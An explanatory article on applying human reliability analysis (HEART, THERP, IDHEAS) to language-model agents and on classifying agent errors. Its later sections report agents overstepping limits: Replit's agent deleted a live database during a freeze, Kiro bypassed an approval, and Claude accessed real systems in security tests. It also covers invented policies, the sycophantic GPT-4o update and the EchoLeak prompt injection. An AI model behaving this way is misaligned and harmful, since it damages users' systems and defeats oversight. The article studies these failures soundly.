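# Language-model agents compared with human operators as sources of error

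## How the probability of human error is estimated

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods that identify the errors people might make in a technical system and estimate how probable each one is. Safety engineers developed it for military systems and nuclear power stations, and analysts now also use it in aviation, rail, chemical plants and hospitals. They usually study operators, meaning people who carry out tasks in a technical system, such as control-room workers, line technicians or clerks.

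AI agents built on language models have begun to take over some of the tasks that operators do. Like people, they make errors at rates that vary with the task and the circumstances, so the calculation used for human error could be tried on them. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what an agent is and partly on how accurate the calculation is for people, which is less certain than the precision of its results implies.

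### Agents and runs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating these steps many times produces a sentence, a page or a computer program. The prompt is the text given to the model, including its instructions. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time.

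A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment form. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then produces its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. For example, an agent that handles supplier invoices might look up an order, compare the amounts, check a second database because they differ, and enter a payment. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

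Two runs of the same task with the same prompt can end differently. One reason is the weighted draw. Developers can switch it off so that the software always takes the most probable token, but some variation usually remains. Servers process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers. The resulting tiny difference in rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Outside conditions also vary. A search may return different pages from one day to the next, or a database may fail to respond. Because the agent's output goes back into its context window, one different word at an early step can change the rest of the run.

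Because of this variation, an agent has an error rate in roughly the same sense as an operator does. The human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error on a given task. If technicians misread a meter three times in 1,000 readings, the probability is 0.003. For an agent, a tester can divide failed runs by all runs. Both figures depend on what counts as an opportunity. If errors occur independently at each step, an error probability of 0.01 per step gives a probability of about 0.18 of at least one error in a twenty-step task, so a per-step figure must be converted before it is compared with a per-run figure.

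### From a task to a probability

In most human reliability methods, analysts first identify possible errors, then place them in a model of the whole system, and then estimate the probability of each error (Boring, *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*).

The estimate usually begins with a task analysis, which breaks a job into steps. In *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021) studied technicians who make a power line safe for maintenance. One of the steps is to check that the line carries no voltage. The analyst lists what could go wrong at each step. In this one, the technician might skip the check, test the wrong line or misread the tester.

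The analyst then decides what type of task the step is and looks up its nominal error probability, which is the probability for that type of task before adjusting for the particular conditions. Next, the analyst adjusts it for performance shaping factors, conditions such as time pressure or the quality of procedures that raise or lower the error probability. Many methods treat these factors as multipliers, so a factor below 1, for unusually good procedures, say, lowers the probability and a factor above 1 raises it. There is no agreed list of factors. Boring counts 15 in good-practice guidance for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but as few as three in one method and as many as 50 in another.

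Dependence is the degree to which one error makes a second more likely. For example, a colleague who repeats the voltage check adds little safety if they just trust the first reading. In the NRC guidance for the SPAR-H method, the analyst adjusts for dependence after applying the performance shaping factors. Recovery is noticing and correcting an error before it does harm, as when the technician sees that the tester's battery is flat and starts again.

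Analysts then put the result into a risk model, typically a fault tree or an event tree, which combines human errors with equipment failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a switch leaves the line live once in 1,000 operations and that the voltage check fails one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, a crew starts work on a live line about once in 10,000 jobs. Cutting the failure rate of either the switch or the check by the same factor would reduce the risk equally. Engineers want a probability largely so that they can make comparisons like this.

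### From THERP to IDHEAS

The pattern goes back to Alan Swain of Sandia National Laboratories, who worked on human error in military systems in the early 1960s. His Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) entered nuclear safety through a US government study of reactor accidents in 1975. The subject became urgent in 1979, when operator error and unclear control-panel signals led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. THERP took its final form in 1983, in Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Performance shaping factors, dependence and recovery all come from THERP.

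THERP is laborious, and in 1985 Jerry Williams proposed a quicker method for use in any industry, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART). Aghaei and colleagues place both in a first generation of methods, concerned mainly with how often errors occur. They describe a second generation meant to explain errors by how people take in and process information. It includes ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) and CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method).

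Simple methods remained in use alongside the newer ones. SPAR-H, whose manual dates from 2005, also uses multipliers. According to Boring and Blackman, the analyst starts from one set error rate for cognitive tasks and another for actions, then modifies them with eight performance shaping factors. The US regulator's latest method is more elaborate. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. It covers 20 factors and separately calculates the chance that the action takes longer than the time available. NRC staff developed it partly because analysts were applying the older methods outside their scope, such as to accidents during shutdown. The NRC's commissioners had also asked for either a single method or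 guidance on which one to use where.

### The HEART formula

HEART shows the arithmetic most plainly. It has nine generic task types, with nominal probabilities from 0.00002 to 0.55, and 38 "error producing conditions", its name for performance shaping factors. Each condition has a multiplier for its worst case. The analyst judges what proportion of that worst case is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

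human error probability = nominal error probability × the product, over all conditions present, of [(multiplier − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

At a proportion of 0 the bracket equals 1 and the condition changes nothing. At a proportion of 1 the full multiplier applies.

Aghaei and colleagues class the voltage check as a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill, for which HEART's nominal error probability is 0.02. A shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors can multiply this value by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of this condition is present, the multiplier becomes (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the human error probability is 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. HEART also gives a range for each nominal value, in this case 0.007 to 0.045, and multiplying it by 5 gives 0.035 to 0.225. Aghaei and colleagues print the lower bound of the nominal range as 0.07, which is evidently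 a misprint because it exceeds the upper bound.

That range leaves out the analyst's own judgement. An assessed proportion of 0.2 would have given an error probability of 0.06, and one of 0.8 would have given 0.18. HEART has little concrete guidance on choosing the proportion, as Aghaei and colleagues complain. The choice of task type can matter far more. In *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024) asked eight experienced nurses to classify the preparation and infusion of a drug in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses settled on HEART's description of a completely familiar, well-designed routine task. Some had suggested "complex task requiring a high level of understanding and skill", because a busy ward doesn't leave enough time to correct errors. The nominal probabilities for those two types, in the table Aghaei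 and colleagues reproduce, are 0.0004 and 0.16, which differ by a factor of 400.

Multiplying can also give a probability above 1, which is impossible. If the full multipliers for rushing (11) and unfamiliarity (17) both applied to the voltage check, the formula would give 0.02 × 11 × 17 = 3.74. An analyst can cap the result at 1, but a result this high suggests that the effects of the conditions don't simply multiply. IDHEAS-ECA instead adds the effects of most factors. The NRC has had Pacific Northwest National Laboratory review the technical basis for this choice.

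The evidence behind the multipliers is uneven. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched some 25,000 papers, abstracts and web sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their multipliers were fit for purpose, including the factor of 11 for time pressure. They revised the other six and added two. The search was extensive, but the result is less reassuring because "fit for purpose" includes conditions on which they found no new evidence either way, and because Williams invented HEART.

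### Predictions compared with real performance

Checking a predicted error probability requires a known value to compare it with, and few are available. In an exercise that Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues summarise, Barry Kirwan and co-workers compared estimates from HEART, THERP and a third method with known values. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for telling a frequent error from a very rare one, but more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

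A more demanding test is the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents in a full-scope reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted the probability of each failure. The teams' methods included HEART, SPAR-H, ATHEANA, CREAM and variants of THERP. The study was blind, so the crews did not know the scenarios, the staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

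In one pair of scenarios, a tube broke inside a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor's coolant to make steam for the turbine, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the other pair, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start emergency cooling before the generators boiled dry. Each pair had a simple version and a complicated one. Failure often meant missing a time limit, though every crew eventually isolated the broken generator.

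| Required action | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the broken generator | Plain scenario | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the broken generator | Steam line also broken, radiation readings absent | 7 of 14 |
| Reduce the coolant pressure | Plain scenario | 1 of 14 |
| Reduce the coolant pressure | Additional pump and spray problem | 2 of 14 |
| Detect a leaking relief valve within five minutes | No clear sign of the leak until later | 7 of 7 |
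| Start emergency cooling before the generators dry out | Plain scenario | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators dry out | Two of three water-level readings wrong | 7 of 10 |

These counts support the basic premise of human reliability analysis, that the same action by similarly trained people can go from rarely failing to failing half the time or more when conditions change. Taken together, the analysts' predictions roughly followed the order of difficulty, but predictions for a single event differed by up to about a factor of 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios, even after the assessors set aside the highest and the lowest. In the loss-of-water scenarios, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. No method was consistently high or low, which undercuts a common regulatory assumption that certain methods reliably err on the side of caution.

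Many analysts also underestimated the probability of failure in the hardest events, which is the most worrying kind of error. One team, using a simplified form of THERP, gave a probability of 0.025 to a failure to detect the leaking valve. All seven crews failed. The team had assumed that a crew following the right emergency procedure had finished its diagnosis, and so left out the interpreting and deciding that crews still do while following a procedure. For the complicated loss-of-water scenario, the same team gave a probability of 0.312 that crews which had missed the first deadline for emergency cooling would still not start it before the core was damaged. None of the seven crews in that position failed. Most teams were too pessimistic here because the usual rules for dependence assume that one failure makes the next more likely, whereas in the simulator new information kept arriving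 and the fault became easier to see.

The crews also varied more than most methods allow for. Small differences in their first actions changed the state of the plant and the problems they faced later, much as an agent's runs diverge. Three crews started emergency cooling in time despite the wrong readings, but two of them succeeded by accident. Their earlier actions had driven up the pressure, and high pressure was a separate trigger for the same step, so they would look reliable in a count of failures.

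Nearly every Halden team used a different method, so it was hard to tell how much of a team's results came from the method and how much from the analysts. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) therefore assigned nine teams to four methods, with at least two teams using each. The teams made predictions about five failure events for four crews at an American plant, though one event yielded no crew data. This time the teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

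The predictions were closer together and somewhat better than at Halden, perhaps because of the visits or because some of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study. Teams still disagreed significantly on every event, including teams that used the same method. They broke the task into different pieces, estimated different times for the same actions, drew different impressions from the interviews and gave different credit for recovery. Forester and colleagues found that teams with similar probabilities sometimes had quite different reasons for them. One team might attribute most of the risk to diagnosis and another to execution, and they would then recommend different fixes.

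The methods are still useful for people because they require an analyst to examine a task step by step, and both simulator studies suggest that predictions depend a good deal on how well this is done. The probabilities are best read as orders of magnitude, and sometimes they are not accurate even to that degree. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. An analyst who uses a HEART multiplier for an agent faces all of this uncertainty, and also has to ask whether a number derived from people applies to a language model at all.

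Agents are easier to measure in one respect, because a tester can run an agent far more often than a human crew. Licensed crews are few and simulator time is expensive, so there are little human data for estimating low error probabilities. When none of 14 crews failed, the NRC study could only place the true error probability between about 0.0001 and 0.13, with 90% confidence, a range so wide that almost any prediction would fall within it. By the same calculation, a thousand agent runs without a failure would lower the upper bound to about 0.002, for that task under those conditions.

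## Arguments for and against treating an agent as an operator

Safety specialists disagree about whether an agent's errors are enough like a person's for this kind of calculation to apply to agents. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether a model's errors cluster on difficult material, and partly about how much similarity the calculation requires.

### The case for the comparison

An agent takes its instructions in ordinary language. If an agent or a clerk is told to pay every invoice that matches its order, and one invoice differs by a cent because of rounding, the instruction does not make clear whether to pay it. Human reliability methods already treat unclear procedures as a performance shaping factor, so they have a category for this problem.

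An agent's failures also depend on context. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) explain that training on very large datasets makes models sensitive to context, which helps them handle unfamiliar situations. This sensitivity also means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in behaviour.

Nobody can list an agent's possible failures from its code. The program that calls the model in a loop may be short and readable, but most of the behaviour comes from the model's billions of numerical parameters, which do not correspond to rules that an engineer could check one by one. Similarly, analysts who study technicians cannot identify possible errors by examining the technician's brain, so they work from the task and from records of past errors.

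Finally, an agent can fail at a task it has just done correctly, and so can a person. *Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimated error rate of about 1.5% for multiplying five-digit numbers, even though people learn the method at school. Evidence that an agent or a person can do a task does not show how often they will do it correctly, and a probability is the natural way to express that.

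Older kinds of reliability engineering, developed for hardware and conventional software, fit language-model agents less well. A pump's failure rate typically falls early in its life as manufacturing defects come to light, stays level for years and then climbs as the pump wears out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. Conventional software does not wear out, but it usually fails the same way on the same input, so a programmer can reproduce a fault, correct it and expect it to stay corrected. A language model's parameters don't wear out either, but the same prompt can succeed once and fail five minutes later. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* that AI systems do age in one sense, because the world drifts away from their training data. The model itself does not change in that case, though.

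These arguments show that an agent's errors should be treated statistically, but they don't show that human error statistics apply to agents. A guide dog also responds to context, has no code to inspect and can fail at a crossing it managed the day before, yet nobody would use HEART's human error probabilities to estimate how often it will fail.

### The case against

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that models' errors are distinguished by their strangeness rather than their frequency or seriousness. They say human errors mostly occur at the edge of a person's knowledge. These errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. They also increase with fatigue and distraction, and people often say so when a task is beyond their knowledge. Many safeguards depend on these patterns. For example,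 casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments.

One argument against treating an agent as an operator is that model errors are scattered across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. The model also sounds equally confident whether it is right or absurdly wrong. A manager who has seen a model correctly explain what makes a product profitable can't assume that its next answer will get the concept of money right. Safeguards designed for difficult tasks, tired workers and people who admit they are unsure would miss such errors.

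If agents' errors are scattered as evenly as Schneier and Sanders suggest, parts of the method for calculating human error would not work for agents. Classifying a task by type would not help an analyst estimate its nominal error probability if errors were no more likely on hard tasks than on easy ones. The analyst would also have no performance shaping factors to multiply by if errors did not vary with conditions. A checker who takes hesitation as a sign of trouble would catch fewer errors. But Schneier and Sanders offer examples, not measurements, and they were describing the models of January 2025. How evenly errors scatter has to be tested, and any model that does better on easy questions than on hard ones already contradicts the strongest version of the claim.

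Schneier and Sanders also concede that models err in some of the ways people do. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer drastically, but the wording of an opinion poll can do the same to people's answers. Models tend to repeat words that were common in their training data, such as familiar place names in answers about obscure places. Schneier and Sanders suggest that this may be a form of the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. Some models retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, as a distracted reader might. Tricks that manipulate people, such as pretending to be someone else, often work on models, but so do some tricks that would fool no person, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters.

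Some safeguards against human error should therefore also help with models. Schneier and Sanders expect double-checking to prevent some errors, although a model may produce a plausible justification for nonsense. They also describe asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that suits models better than people because people would soon lose patience.

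Some of what looks like human reliability comes from the environment people work in. *Humans are very reliable agents*, another LessWrong post, estimates that US drivers make one fatal error in ten billion decisions, based on roughly one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. Commenters objected that a driver can correct most bad decisions with the next one, and that roads, vehicles and jobs have been adapted to the mistakes people tend to make. An agent in the same job would lose some of that protection. HEART's nominal probabilities have a similar limitation, since they describe people doing work that other people designed for them.

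Another objection, from software operations, is that agents can cause incidents without exactly making an error, by pursuing their goals in ways a person would not. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) discusses agents whose actions led to security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It compares the agents to a teammate who uses previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. An analyst who asks what a sensible technician might get wrong would probably not anticipate such an action. People are complicated too, but their colleagues know roughly what to expect of them. The blog's author expects models to become harder to reason about as they become more capable.

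### What the methods need

These arguments run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Agents behave like people, making similar errors in similar conditions.
- Agents work inside like people, with something equivalent to human attention or stress producing the errors.
- Methods made for people work on agents.

Schneier and Sanders mainly dispute that agents behave like people, while other arguments concern how the inner workings of neural networks differ from those of brains. Neither kind of argument settles whether methods designed for human operators work for agents.

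One argument for treating an agent as an operator is that HEART's formula doesn't describe what goes on in anyone's head. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about automated driving in *Human-Autonomy Teams*. They write that autonomous systems make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people, but that internal and external factors can still influence what the systems do.

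The arithmetic requires error rates that are stable functions of conditions an analyst can observe. The same task under the same conditions must have the same probability of error, even though individual runs still end differently. The error rate in one set of runs must also predict the rate in a new set, at least until the developer changes the model. Finally, the analyst must be able to establish the conditions before the run, such as the number of steps or the use of a tool that often fails.

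Suppose an agent enters a wrong payment in 2% of runs when the supplier database responds and in 10% when it does not. If the same gap appears next month with different invoices, the analyst can use a factor of 5 for an unresponsive database, whether or not a clerk would react the same way. But suppose the 10% ranges from 1% to 40% depending on the order of the columns in the invoice. The analyst can add column order to the list of conditions and measure again. If the analyst keeps finding incidental features that matter as much, the method fails because the list of conditions is never complete.

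By this test, the strangeness of an agent's errors is less of a problem, because bizarre errors can still occur at a steady rate. If errors were scattered evenly over all subjects, a single rate would cover them and the arithmetic would be easier. The errors would still be hard to anticipate and to notice afterwards. An analyst can imagine a technician misreading a meter because the analyst has misread things too, but would have to rely partly on records of actual runs to anticipate an agent's errors.

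Applying human error figures to agents requires much stronger assumptions than applying only the structure of the calculation. HEART's multiplier of 11 for time pressure applies to an agent only if time pressure affects agents about as much as it affects people. A multiplier measured on agents would not depend on that similarity. The methods are precise to within an order of magnitude at best for people, so it would be unfair to demand more precision for agents. Each part of the human calculation, from instructions to fatigue, should be judged by whether an agent's error rate changes with an observable condition and whether the change is roughly the same size when someone measures it again.

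### Attempts to extend the methods

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used HEART, THERP or SPAR-H to calculate the probability of an agent's own errors. The closest work, much of it from nuclear and process safety, mostly either lists factors without giving error rates or deals with the person working alongside the AI.

Bellay and colleagues, at the research organisation Battelle, borrow the most freely from research on human error. They take the "dirty dozen", a well-known list of twelve causes of human error, and give each an equivalent in agents. For example, the equivalent of fatigue is a decision that needs more context than the agent can process, and the equivalent of stress is an environment that changes faster than the model can respond. Some of the pairings are loose. In their table, they match lack of assertiveness to output that is not relevant enough for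 later parts of the system, but in their discussion they match it to losing track of earlier instructions. The list may help an analyst think of what could go wrong, but it does not show how often each problem occurs.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues apply performance shaping factors to both driverless taxis and the remote staff who assist them. They treat the condition of the vehicle's sensors and its available energy, memory and processing power as equivalents of an operator's alertness and fatigue. For experience, they propose "system maturity", which covers the data the system has encountered, its test results and the range of conditions it is certified for. These factors come closer to meeting the test because an engineer could observe most of them, but the researchers estimate no probabilities and say validation remains a challenge.

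Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI that assists a person. An analyst could place it under an existing factor such as the human-machine interface or task complexity. It could even come under teamwork if people began to regard it as more like a person than like software, which Skogstad and colleagues thought sounded like science fiction in 2024. They object to all these options because nobody set the existing values with AI in mind. Analysts who keep using such methods would ideally have new task types and factors made for AI.

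Practitioners have made looser proposals. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* recommends SHERPA, a method for predicting errors step by step, whose task descriptions have always allowed non-human agents. Human Reliability adds failures specific to AI, such as invented information and nonsensical miscalculations. *Extending HOP to include AI*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, brings agents into Human and Organizational Performance (HOP), a workplace-safety approach, as "performers" that fail differently from people.

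Other sources apply human reliability methods only to people. The web page *Human Reliability Analysis* concludes that the methods SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA need structural changes to cover an operator who takes advice from an AI system and may follow wrong advice or override correct advice. All its figures are illustrative because data are lacking on how often people err with such advice in nuclear settings. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, expects methods that start from the human role to remain usable, but leaves open whether analysts should assess the AI separately or together with the operator. Bye also contrasts the 94% accuracy that might satisfy an AI engineer with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires.

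Mishra and colleagues prefer measures of equipment and software reliability, such as the mean time between failures, and reserve THERP for the people who develop and operate the system. One of their measures, the probability of software failure on demand, is the number of failures divided by the number of demands. The human error probability is calculated the same way, so the choice between the two traditions has little effect on the counting and mainly affects which conditions an analyst examines to explain the count.

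The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators also start from engineering. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) advises developers to begin with existing safety standards, identify where these do not fit AI, and choose technology simple enough to leave few unknown types of failure. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for control actions that are unsafe if omitted, mistimed or done wrongly. The paper applies this method to handovers between a person and an AI controller and gives separate causes of unsafe actions for each, such as misplaced trust for the person and gaps in training data for the machine.

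In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulate control-room crews with language models. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) proposes using the models to support analysts. Both uses differ from treating an agent as an operator, because the errors under study are still people's.

Researchers have, however, measured agents on an operator's task. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* reports 100 trials each of a single agent and a team made up of a leader, a planner and an executor, on a 26-step procedure for restarting a reactor after a shutdown. Overall completion was about 66% for the single agent and 78% for the team. Each feature of the team reduced some kinds of failure and introduced others. The failure categories came from records of the runs,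 not from a human reliability method, but an analyst could treat the team arrangement as a performance shaping factor that multiplied the uncompleted share by about 0.64. Testing whether that factor is stable would require trials on other procedures.

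## Classifying agents' errors with schemes made for people

Anyone counting errors first has to decide what counts as an error, and usually also how to classify each one. The kind of error affects the remedy. A cover over a switch helps an operator who keeps knocking it by accident, but not one who has misunderstood what the switch does. Psychologists and safety engineers have several schemes for classifying human errors, and researchers have recently begun to adapt these to agents or to build new ones from records of agents' runs.

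### The main schemes for human error

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason developed one of the most widely used schemes. As *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains, it first divides errors by whether the person's plan was right. A wrong plan is a mistake, even if the person carries it out well. If the plan is right but carried out wrongly, the error is a slip or a lapse. A slip is a faulty action, such as typing the wrong number. A lapse happens in the person's head and is typically a failure of memory, often because they have too much to remember.

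Reason's scheme also includes violations, which are intentional, such as skipping part of a procedure. *OntoPret* (2025), a proposed framework for machines that interpret human behaviour, treats the difference between a slip and a violation as crucial, because a machine working alongside someone should respond to each differently.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, sorted errors by how the person was controlling their behaviour at the time. Skill-based behaviour is well practised and needs little conscious attention. *Degradation and Failure Mechanisms of Complex Systems* (2021) gives driving as an example and notes that even a very short distraction while driving can cause a slip or a lapse. In rule-based behaviour, the person applies a familiar rule, such as checking first whether a dead appliance is plugged in. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has no such rule and must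 reason from general knowledge. Errors in both rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour are classed as mistakes.

These schemes work best when an investigator can watch or question the person. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, points out that Rasmussen's categories came from detailed observation of experienced professionals. It adds that someone would have to test whether Norman and Reason's categories can be applied reliably to a finished spreadsheet, where a wrong plan may leave no trace. An agent's log is more informative than a finished spreadsheet because it can contain every tool call and often some written reasoning, but it doesn't show for certain what the agent's plan was.

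Two other schemes depend less on intention. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels. From lowest to highest, they are the unsafe act, its preconditions (such as the physical environment), unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. IDHEAS has five functions, from detection to coordination between teams, and an analyst can ask which one failed without first asking what the operator meant to do.

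### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw on both of these approaches. They study incidents, meaning events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, and trace each one back through a chain of causes of three types.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that formats the model's inputs and passes its requests to tools. For example, in April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

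Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the available information in a particular use of an agent. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders. When a limit on requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice. An analyst who saw only the advice might blame the model rather than the request limit.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain and are closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four, which correspond to the IDHEAS functions without coordination between teams. They illustrate all four with a coding agent that has to add payments, through the payment company Stripe, to a web application:

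- **Observation:** the agent overlooks an address in the code that already handles certain requests, and plans a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it misinterprets what a subscription is, so it doesn't write code to bill customers repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe supplies components that carry less security risk.
- **Action execution:** it writes the code without adequate error handling.

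The example shows how the categories can separate faults that would all appear as "payments don't work". It also shows how much an analyst has to infer. Code for repeat billing could be missing because the agent misunderstood subscriptions, as in the example, overlooked a line in the requirements, or stopped too early, and the finished code would look the same in each case.

Ezell and colleagues say they do not assume that agents have human-like cognition or that the four steps map perfectly onto what agents do. They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, and use the categories to suggest hypotheses. This makes the scheme easier to defend, but it also removes the distinction between errors and violations. Under their definition, an agent that manipulates a user into buying a product, instead of finding one that meets the user's needs, has made a cognitive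 error. An analyst would probably classify it under decision-making, where Ezell and colleagues list the wrong choice of goals.

The boundaries between the three types of cause are also unclear. A badly specified reward in training could be a system factor, because it is part of how developers built the agent, or a contextual one, because it encodes the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps identify a fix. That is sensible for a single investigation, but it would make counts from different investigators hard to combine. They do not report a trial in which independent analysts classified the same incidents.

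They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch either the malicious input or the harmful output. The contextual factor was an inbox that outsiders could send text to.

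The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, which in a person would be a mistake, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be closer to a violation. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need detailed logs, the model's written reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences to investigate further, and Microsoft has not made these public. A filter that blocked the email would have prevented the error in either case.

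### Four documented failures

The schemes can be tried on the many failures in public incident records. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases. The paper does not sort them into slips, mistakes and violations or by Ezell and colleagues' categories, so the classifications in this table are only illustrative.

| What happened | Norman and Reason | Cognitive error |
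|---|---|---|
| Google's coding agent Antigravity, while clearing one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition | Slip | Action execution |
| OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 | Mistake | Decision-making |
| A support agent for the code editor Cursor explained a login bug by citing a company policy that did not exist | No good fit | Understanding, loosely |
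| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes | Lapse, mistake or violation | Observation or decision-making |

The deletion of the partition looks like a slip because the plan, to clear a cache, seems right and the command went too far, but this assumes that the plan is known. An investigator can ask a human operator what they were trying to do, and although the answer may be self-serving, the operator did have an intention. With an agent, the nearest equivalent is the reasoning that many models write before they act. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a category called "action mismatch" for actions that contradict the agent's preceding reasoning. Coders can look for this in a log, but written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues warn, so the category strictly records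 a mismatch between two pieces of output.

The egg purchase is easier to classify. The agent treated a request for information as a request to buy, so its plan was wrong, but it carried the plan out correctly.

The invented policy is hard to classify for a different reason. If a human support worker told customers about a non-existent rule, an investigator would want to know whether the worker had misremembered, guessed or lied. None of these obviously describes a model that produces a plausible explanation because such explanations are common in support messages. Ezell and colleagues list conclusions drawn from insufficient information under "understanding", which is close, but suggests that the agent had some information about the policy. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making "invention of new information" a separate category. A coder only has to check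 whether a statement has a basis in the agent's instructions, context or tool results.

Replit's agent later reported that it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. This report is weak evidence of a violation, even though it reads like a confession. The model wrote it after the deletion, with both the freeze instruction and the result available to it, and might have written the same thing even if the instruction had played no part in the deletion. The agent could have failed to take account of the instruction, as in a lapse, or treated the deletion command as an exception to the freeze, as in a mistake.

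HFACS avoids some of this difficulty because its upper levels describe the organisation, not the agent. Wang and colleagues recount how Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval required for changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about thirteen hours. Under HFACS, letting the agent inherit that access is a failure of supervision, whatever led the model to use it.

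### Mistakes and violations in Anthropic's security tests

An act counts as a violation only if the person knew the rule. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is, even for a model's developer, to establish whether an agent knew a rule. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

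In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to Claude's false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise, which would make them mistakes. By September, it had changed its assessment and judged that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

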